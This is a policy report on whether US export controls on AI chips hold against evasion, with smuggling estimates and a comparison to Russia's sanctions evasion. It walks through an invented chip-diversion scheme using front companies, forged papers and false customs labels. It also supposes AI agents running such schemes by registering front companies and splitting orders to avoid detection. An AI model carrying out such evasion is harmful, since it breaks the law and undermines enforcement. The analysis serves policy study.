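# Can export controls and sanctions on AI hold against automated evasion?

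## What the controls restrict, and what it means for them to hold

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a licence. Sanctions are penalties that bar dealings with named states, companies or people, often by freezing their assets and cutting their access to finance. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to slow China's progress in AI, mainly by limiting its supply of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Some buyers have evaded the rules with front companies, false papers and middlemen. Much of that work is correspondence and paperwork, which AI systems now do well, so the controls may have to withstand automated evasion that their drafters did not anticipate.

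### Who makes and enforces the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes and runs the export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Its authority extends to resale from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a company in Singapore can break US law by selling a server built in Taiwan.

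The Treasury administers sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control, which keeps the main list of people and companies with whom Americans may not deal. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, BIS handles civil and administrative penalties while the Justice Department prosecutes wilful or knowing violations, and the two kinds of case often run in parallel. Investigations start with visits to the declared user, cargo that officers detain at a port, or a whistleblower. The agencies' roles are less separate in practice. When BIS issued its latest chip rule in November 2026, its press release credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

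### Chips

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, responded by making versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. BIS closed this loophole in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the licence requirement for the whole of China. Applications faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse them by default.

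BIS relaxed the policy in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials now review exports of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful model, case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, has a TPP of about 15,800.

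The conditions are demanding. The exporter has to certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export, so chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry. Applications to export faster chips still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to sell to Chinese companies' operations in third countries.

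This trade has largely stopped. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company's interim chief executive then told investors that shipments had stopped, but did not explain why. Beijing had its own reasons to hold the chips back, because it wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared American export controls.

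Under the newest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely sources of leaks. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

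### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting them in a data centre abroad and using them over the internet. For years this was plainly lawful. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Before the rule changed, the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China that favours tighter controls, cited reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia.

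The November rule narrows this route by restricting the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing this by the H100's score gives roughly 760 H100-equivalents (H100e), the capacity of 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

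The licence requirement also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so a good deal of existing rental is still in its grace period in December 2026. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Smaller rentals fall below the threshold, so a network of evaders might try to split one large job into many smaller ones.

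### Access to a model through an account

Most users of a leading AI model open an account, send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back, without ever having a copy of the model. BIS had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export as long as the foreigner could not download it.

It briefly departed from that view in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's account in MLex (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality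 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days, in a letter of 30 June stating that a licence is "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026).

No published rule has since made ordinary account access depend on an export licence, but there is an unpublished federal framework whose scope nobody outside it can describe with confidence. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order in June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the White House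 approves releases. The unpublished framework was in place by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and lists as unknown which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without the developer's permission. The United States has issued export controls on weights themselves only once, and it never enforced them. The Biden administration issued these controls in its last days, in January 2025, as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system for chips and a new export classification for the unpublished weights of models trained with the most computing power. Exporters had until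 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The November 2026 rule removed it, including the classification for weights, and BIS notes in the rule that it never enforced the framework. No general control on weights appears to have taken its place, although the chips used to produce them are under a detailed and much-amended regime. In late October, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, was still discussing the licensing of weights as something a government might build, and whether weights count as protected speech was unsettled. The unpublished framework could contain some restriction on weights, but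 an exporter cannot look it up.

### How an evasion network handles an order

In an invented example from the summer of 2025, an AI developer in Shenzhen wants 256 H100 chips, which come in 32 servers of eight chips each. It has no prospect of a licence, so it pays a broker in Hong Kong. The broker registers a company in Kuala Lumpur, gives it a local director and a website, and presents it as a new cloud provider. This is a front company, which poses as the real buyer. Many front companies are also shell companies, which have no real business of their own. The front company orders the servers from a reseller in the United States and signs a statement that they will stay in Malaysia.

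The reseller must now run a know-your-customer check to establish who its customer is and who owns that customer. It asks for ownership records and proof that the customer's data centre has enough power and cooling. The broker sends a forged lease and a forged customer contract. The developer sends payment through a trading firm in Hong Kong and then the front company to the reseller, whose bank sees only money arriving from Malaysia.

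A carrier flies the crates to Kuala Lumpur. Up to this point, all the documents agree. In a warehouse near the airport, workers change the labels, and a second carrier takes the crates to Hong Kong under a customs declaration for "adapter modules". A logistics company there acts as the receiver and drives them over the border to Shenzhen. Diversion means redirecting goods from the declared destination to a barred one, as happened here. The evasion network is everyone and everything that made the diversion possible: the broker, the companies, the payment channel and the carriers.

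US prosecutors alleged similar methods in charges they brought in 2025, which Morrison Foerster summarise. According to the charges, smugglers used fake contracts that named Malaysian users, and they relabelled chips and declared them as adapters. The same order would now need a licence for Malaysia, so the broker would have to choose another country or invent an American parent company.

The reseller, the bank, the carriers and the customs officers each see only one part of the order, and each part looks acceptable on its own. A BIS officer could discover that the servers aren't at the Malaysian data centre, but only if someone sends the officer to check. Fewer parties control the start of the supply chain, because every Nvidia chip comes from Nvidia and its manufacturer, whatever route it takes afterwards. A step that all routes must pass through and few parties control is called a chokepoint.

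### Denial, delay and cost

People who argue about whether export controls "work" often mean different things. A control holds to the extent that it still denies its target what it wants, delays the target in getting it, or makes the target spend more money or effort to get it. Denial means that the target gets none of it, or not enough. Leakage, the quantity that reaches the target despite the control, is directly relevant only to denial.

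An example with invented figures shows how much the three can differ. A company wants 1,000 chips. Without the control, it would pay $30,000 for each and have them all in two months. Under the control, it buys them from smugglers at $45,000 each, and the last of them arrive after ten months.

| Sense of "hold" | Without the control | With the control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 1,000 chips | 1,000 chips | Fails: everything leaked |
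| Delay | 2 months | 10 months | Holds: 8 months lost |
| Cost | $30 million | $45 million | Holds: 50 per cent more |

The control left the company with too little computing power for eight months of a fast-moving race, even though a newspaper that counted only the chips would report a complete failure. The example also assumes that the company could find the extra $15 million. On a fixed budget of $30 million, it could have bought only 666 chips at the smugglers' price, so the control would have denied it a third of the chips it wanted by raising the cost.

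The House committee judges controls by whether they deny China the technology. Its example of success is the policy, begun in 2019, of keeping the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, which it says "has held" because China still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. Its evidence on AI chips is more mixed than its tone suggests. It finds smuggling and gaps in the law, but it also reports that Chinese developers have turned to smaller models that need less computing power, as one would expect if chips were scarce or expensive.

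Any such judgement also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the controls. A count of chips in mainland China in November 2026 would have been low, and an American official might have taken credit for it, but China's own government was keeping out the H200s that were in Hong Kong. Licensed sales, by contrast, add to China's computing power but are not leakage, because the United States agreed to them.

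### What counts as automated evasion

An evasion network can rely on AI to two quite different degrees. In AI-assisted evasion, people run the scheme and use AI for individual tasks. The broker in the invented order might have a chatbot write the front company's website, the forged lease and answers in good English to the reseller's questions. He still decides whom to approach and what to do when a reseller turns him down.

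In AI-enabled evasion, AI agents run whole schemes with little human direction. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools and accounts. The broker would give them a budget and tell them to obtain 256 chips. The agents would register the companies, write to forty resellers at once, and replace any front company that drew suspicion. People would still have to move the crates, and someone might have to put their name to the company. "Automated targets" are evaders who use AI in either way.

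Real cases will fall between the two, and it may be hard to tell from outside which kind an investigator has found. A workable test is how many schemes one person can run at a time. If AI only improves the broker's letters, he can still handle only a few orders, so a reseller who catches him stops a fair part of his business. But once agents respond to refusals and start new attempts for him, catching one front company may disrupt his business very little.

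## Measuring how much gets past a control

Smugglers don't report their sales, so every figure for leakage is an estimate. Analysts have based these estimates on criminal cases, sellers' advertisements, customs records and black-market prices. For AI chips, all of these methods produce very wide ranges.

The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent probability that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not those rented abroad. At 660,000 H100e, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's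 *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That could be a fair description for a company that sells worldwide, even if Epoch AI is right about China.

### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and by counting those that reached users in China. For the first estimate, its researchers built a database of diversion allegations from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and investigative journalism. They left out attempts that they knew had failed. The database covers about 157,000 chips, many of them faster than the H100, equivalent in total to about 282,000 H100s.

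Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that total. Charges against employees of the server maker Super Micro account for about 141,000 H100e, and chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling, account for about 111,000. The smallest of the other ten cases involves a college student with six chips, and the largest involves 10,000 chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If so, more than a third of the database's total may have to be removed.

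Epoch AI adjusts the raw count in three ways. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it assumes that about 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. Some chips may never have reached China, so for each large case it sets a range for how many did, from half to all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers and from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Finally, to include undiscovered smuggling, it estimates the total by dividing the known cases by the detection rate, which is the share of evasion that authorities or journalists discover.

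A simplified version, with a single value for each input, shows how much depends on that last step:

total = alleged chips × accuracy × share that arrived ÷ detection rate

As an illustration, multiplying Epoch AI's 282,000 H100e by 80 per cent accuracy and an assumed 60 per cent arrival rate gives about 135,000 H100e before the final division.

| Detection rate | Illustrative total |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,354,000 H100e |
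| 25 per cent | 541,000 H100e |
| 60 per cent | 226,000 H100e |
| 80 per cent | 169,000 H100e |

Every row uses the same evidence, yet the highest total is eight times the lowest. Epoch AI's full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its range and records the spread of results. Its median estimate for diversion was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

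Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5 per cent. The difference barely changes the central estimate. It matters more at the low end, where the illustrative total is 169,000 using the main text's range and 226,000 using the note's.

Neither range comes from data on chips. Epoch AI drew on detection rates that it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can go back through the records and find earlier deals. That is a reasonable argument for a figure higher than the share of shipments that officers stop at the border. But a tax authority can estimate how much it usually misses by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and no comparable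 check of chip exports supports the 25 per cent figure.

The method also handles new cases poorly. Grunewald cites a report in *The Information*, based on two people's accounts, that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more chips than Epoch AI's whole database contains, though the two may overlap. An analyst who kept the detection rate at 25 per cent would add four chips to the estimated total for every newly reported chip. But the old estimate may already have counted those chips as undetected, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total should stay the same.

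### Counting the sellers

The second estimate starts in China, where selling the controlled chips is not illegal and dealers advertise openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had tried this approach earlier. For *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS describes the data as "patchy and likely unreliable". Dealers can advertise chips they only hope to get, and more than one can list the same server.

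Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, a range taken from CNAS. Newspaper reporting that summer is consistent with this. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, though its reporters spoke to only 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops, of which its reporters spoke to only 11. Epoch AI's range for each seller's volume is 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

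Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips for 2024, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely because every input would have to be at its limit, but they show how quickly the uncertainty compounds. Using the middle of each range, about 75 sellers with roughly 1,565 chips each, gives about 118,000.

Chinese companies that organise their own smuggling never appear in this market, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and raises its estimate to cover the rest. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US government had banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The *Financial Times* reported that a single seller moved almost $400 million of chips in that period. The resale model's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is about 700,000 H100e, with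 a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### How far the estimates agree

Epoch AI reached 660,000 by averaging the two models, with more weight on the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The result is still closer to the resale figure because both models produce a long tail of very high totals, and averaging results from two such distributions raises the median.

Averaging the two models also narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. But the models share some evidence. Five small cases appear in both, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 were the ones prosecutors later attributed to Super Micro's employees. The uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

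Two other public estimates are similar. CNAS extrapolated from known cases to about 140,000 chips for 2024. Its model has two routes, one in which shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and another in which real cloud companies buy large quantities and pass some of the chips on. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds its own simulation for 2025.

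| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the gap between the last two comes from the types of chip they assume. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk assumes fewer Blackwell chips. Without converting to H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's total is 466,000 chips, while the CNAS figure for 2024 and the ChinaTalk figure for 2025 add up to 378,000.

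The three estimates don't independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on CNAS's work. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. News of the Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The estimated share of China's computing power that comes from smuggled chips depends on whether the total includes chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including rented chips, which would make the smuggled share about 16 per cent. Without the rented chips, the share is about 25 per cent, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimate of one third.

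A companion article for ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Subtracting the legal supply from such a total would give a poor estimate of smuggling, because ChinaTalk's range for rented chips runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, a spread nearly three times its estimate for smuggling.

### Comparing two countries' customs records

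Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on catching anyone. When goods cross a border, one country records an export and the other an import. Analysts compare the two records, a method called mirror trade statistics, and a large mismatch can be a sign that someone lied on one side.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's April estimate, describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, which falls short of proof.

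Smuggling could easily produce such a gap. An exporter has a reason to deceive Malaysian customs, especially since July 2025, when Malaysia began to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The Chinese importer often has less to hide. In October 2026 Malaysian officers stopped 30 AI servers, worth $12.2 million, in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipment's papers described them as electric components bound for another Asian country, which officials did not name. If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia's statistics would not have recorded it as an export of servers.

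There are innocent explanations too. Customs codes are broad, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* warns that the codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Two customs services may also classify the same machine differently. Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, whereas exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sells ordinary servers to a Hong Kong distributor that resells them to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China may record an import from Malaysia, without anyone making a false statement. Some countries also exclude goods in transit through free trade zones from their export figures.

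Differences in timing and in how freight costs are counted also create gaps, but not a sixfold one. Misclassification and trade through Hong Kong could produce a gap that large. Comparing the gap before and after July 2025 could help distinguish them from smuggling, since a new permit requirement should change smugglers' behaviour much more than it changes how customs officers classify laptops.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled servers, valued at the maker's prices and with the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would amount to roughly 180,000 H100 equivalents. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's total, which is plausible for one important route. The number would be lower if the importers declared black-market prices.

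The method misses any shipment that carries the same false description at both borders, and it cannot identify particular deals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records that named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese procurement records, it found another 56 chips that universities and research institutes had bought. The count leaves out any chips that the records did not name, and C4ADS considers it almost certainly too low.

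### What black-market prices reveal

Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. In one of its cases, a broker received $103 million for chips with a maker's price of about $50 million, while in another, a broker received $230 million for $180 million worth.

Prices have since risen well beyond that. In June 2026, traders told the *Financial Times* that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips had more than doubled in price in six months, from 4 million yuan (relayed by TechNews in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍*, 2026). 凤凰网's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) put the price at over 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, compared with about $400,000 in the United States. By late November the asking price was up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026).

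These prices could mean that the illegal trade is booming, but they could equally mean that fewer chips are getting through. In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, James (2026) links the June rise to tighter enforcement and a freeze at customs, which also tripled the price of servers with the five-year-old A100. In *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, 方 (2026) reported in December that dealers in Shenzhen were quoting $3 million for a B300 server but had none to sell, so that figure is not really a market price.

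The cost of renting B300 chips in China had also risen, by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, while in the United States it fell by about 7 per cent from its October level, 方 reports. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as they liked, competition would push the premium down towards the cost of smuggling. A fivefold price suggests that they can't, at least for the newest chips. The price is therefore better evidence that the control raises costs than that it leaks, and on its own it doesn't show how many chips get through.

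### Evidence, assumption and automation

Part of Epoch AI's estimate is well supported, but that part is much smaller than 660,000. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and only half of Super Micro's did, the known cases would still total about 100,000 H100e, before any discount for false reports. Indictments, sales contracts and photographs support a figure of roughly that size, though courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

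The rest is mostly assumption. The illustrative calculation uses a 25 per cent detection rate, so three of every four smuggled chips it counts are ones that no prosecutor or journalist has reported. The average dealer's volume and the share of chips that bypass dealers are also informed guesses. These guesses are sensible, and ignoring undetected smuggling would be worse, but more news stories of the same kind will not show whether they are right.

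The detection rate is also the input that automation is most likely to change. Epoch AI sets it fairly high because catching a repeat offender leads investigators to earlier deals. Large orders also attract attention. One broker's $120 million sale was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. AI agents could split such an order among dozens of front companies that share no address, director or writing style. A scheme with fewer human participants also has fewer people who might reveal it. Catching one company would therefore reveal much less about the others. Counts of sellers would also become less reliable, since one operator with AI agents could pose as fifty shops.

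Suppose, with invented figures, that smugglers move 500,000 H100e in one year and investigators detect 25 per cent, or 125,000. The next year the smugglers automate and move a million, and investigators detect 10 per cent, or 100,000. The drop in detected chips looks like progress, and an analyst who still assumed a 25 per cent detection rate would estimate that only 400,000 had been smuggled. Black-market prices would be a useful warning because they don't depend on detection. If the number of detected chips and the premium on smuggled ones both fell while demand did not, the more likely explanation would be that more chips were getting through.

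## How Russia kept buying controlled electronics after 2022

Russia's purchases of Western electronics are better documented than chip smuggling into China, estimates of which depend heavily on a few large cases, because most of the goods Russia bought crossed borders openly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several partners banned exports to Russia of parts used in weapons. China, India, Turkey and the Central Asian countries did not join this coalition. Companies there could often resell the same parts to Russia without breaking local law, and local customs services recorded many of the sales. Economists have used those records to track how Russian buyers responded as the coalition tightened its rules.

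### 2022: direct sales stop and detours begin

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, analysed monthly exports by six-digit customs codes, which sort goods into several thousand types. Direct EU exports to Russia dropped sharply after the sanctions of March 2022, while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. All three countries are in a customs union with Russia, so goods that enter one of them can travel on to Russia without a customs inspection. A German manufacturer could sell in good faith to a trading company in Kyrgyzstan, which could resell the goods to a Russian factory.

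In a later version of the study, Chupilkin and colleagues document an even simpler method. The exporter names a country bordering Russia, such as Kazakhstan, as the destination and sends the goods overland through Russia, where they stay. The exporting country then records an export that the declared destination never records as an import. Juniewicz found a similar mismatch in the server trade between Malaysia and China.

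Some exporters may also have lied about the goods themselves. Javorcik (2023) noticed that Eurasian trade was growing in products that closely resembled sanctioned ones. An exporter could, for instance, avoid the licence required for an industrial X-ray machine by declaring it as a dental one. She could not tell from the statistics how often this happened.

JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that in 2022 and 2023 European and American exports to Kyrgyzstan rose almost sevenfold against their pre-war trend, and those to Armenia 2.6-fold, though both countries had bought little before. In dollars, exports grew far more to Turkey ($55.5 billion) and the United Arab Emirates ($35.6 billion) than to Russia's neighbour Kazakhstan ($10.4 billion). These figures cover all goods, and a good part of those goods probably stayed in their declared destinations.

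The customs union seems to have been a fairly small route for weapons parts. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which employs all three *Eurasian roundabout* economists, described the scale of evasion as limited (Usov, in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*). In *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, Simola (2023) compared the first halves of 2021 and 2023. She found that imports of some products from Central Asia and the Caucasus had grown dramatically, but these countries still had only a moderate share of Russia's imports, and China was by far the largest supplier.

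### 2023: China and Hong Kong take over

In 2023 the coalition drew up a list of "common high-priority" goods so that exporters, banks and customs officers would know which sales to watch most closely. The list now covers 50 customs codes in six tiers, from the integrated circuits in guided missiles to ball bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports of these goods. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so the institute adds up the sales to Russia that other countries report.

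Right after the invasion, Russia's imports of these goods fell to well under half of their earlier average. By late 2022 China had begun to fill the gap. According to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), China's share of the trade more than doubled within months and reached about 75 per cent in 2023. The total value still stayed down by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level, although Russia's arms factories needed more parts than before.

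An earlier, much gloomier report by the institute put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 at $8.77 billion, only 10 per cent below the level before the sanctions. Part of the difference probably comes from the data. Researchers could still get fairly complete records of individual Russian customs transactions for 2023, whereas the tracker relies on what Russia's trading partners report. Risinger and colleagues warn that those partners, especially China and Hong Kong, report too little. Their tracker is therefore more reliable for comparing types of goods than for measuring total imports.

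China's large share also overstates how far Russia had switched to Chinese technology. Almost half of the battlefield goods that Russia imported in those ten months came from companies based in coalition countries, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, a summary of the institute's earlier report. Most of these companies made the parts in factories abroad, and distributors in China, Hong Kong and Turkey resold them. Ribakova (2024), an economist who worked on this research, told a US Senate committee in February 2024 that Russia's military still relied heavily on American and allied components.

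Russian buyers coped better with controls on some goods than on others. The table combines results from the tracker's first edition and its second, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026).

| Goods | Main sources before the invasion | Main sources since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits for precision weapons | The Netherlands, about $20 million a month | Hong Kong | Hong Kong's sales hardly replace the Dutch supply |
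| Static converters (power electronics) | Coalition countries and China, about equally | China, 95 per cent in 2025 | China replaced nearly all of the coalition's supply |
| Parts for radar, transmitters and displays | China, 39 per cent | China, 81 per cent in 2025 | China's own sales fell by more than half |
| Bearings and optical parts | China, France, Germany and Britain | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand joined the suppliers | Probably little decline |
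| Computer-controlled machine tools | Mostly coalition countries | China | Imports rose |

A supplier's share can be misleading, as it is for radar and display parts. If China's sales at least halved while its share of the total rose from 39 to 81 per cent, the total must have shrunk by about three quarters or more. China became dominant in that trade mainly because most other suppliers had left.

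Integrated circuits are the most important category for judging controls on chips. Few companies make them, and China could not supply substitutes in the quantities Russia wanted. Russian buyers seem to have anticipated the problem, since Dutch shipments to Russia more than tripled to $63 million in December 2021. After the controls began, they turned to Hong Kong, a huge re-export market where Western chips are plentiful. They probably bought some Western chips there at a markup, but the quantities suggest that they could not buy freely.

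### What Russia pays

Trade in a good can recover while its price stays high. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025), economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), measured prices by dividing the value of other countries' exports to Russia by their quantity for each type of good. They found that the prices of sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions.

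RBC-Ukraine's *China hikes prices for Russian military industry* reports that the median price of controlled imports rose by 75 per cent, while prices for other goods stayed roughly stable. General inflation or higher freight costs would have raised both. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* cites another BOFIT comparison, which found that Chinese export prices to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while prices for similar goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. Turkish sellers charged Russia 25 to 55 per cent more for sanctioned goods.

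Rising prices can hide a fall in the volume of trade. RBC-Ukraine says that by 2024 the cost of the ball bearings China sent to Russia had risen by 76 per cent, while the volume had fallen by 13 per cent. If that cost is total spending, each unit cost about twice as much as before. The institute's figure for 2023 could also understate the fall in volume. If spending fell by 10 per cent and prices rose by 50 per cent, Russia would have bought 40 per cent fewer parts.

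The KSE Institute's own estimates instead measure the premium Russia pays over other buyers at a given time, so a premium of 100 per cent means double the price. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China charged its other customers, a premium of about 300 per cent. But Russia's premium over the world market price, across all its purchases, was below 50 per cent for most of the war. It seems to have declined recently, and Risinger and Hilgenstock have yet to explain why.

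These two results are compatible because they use different comparisons, and because sellers outside China charge Russia little or no premium in the two most valuable tiers of goods. The lower figure better reflects the overall burden on Russia, since it covers all its suppliers. Even the 300 per cent figure may partly reflect a change in what Russia orders. One customs code covers cheap and expensive versions of a product, and a factory that has lost its German supplier is likely to order the best Chinese version. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, before the invasion.

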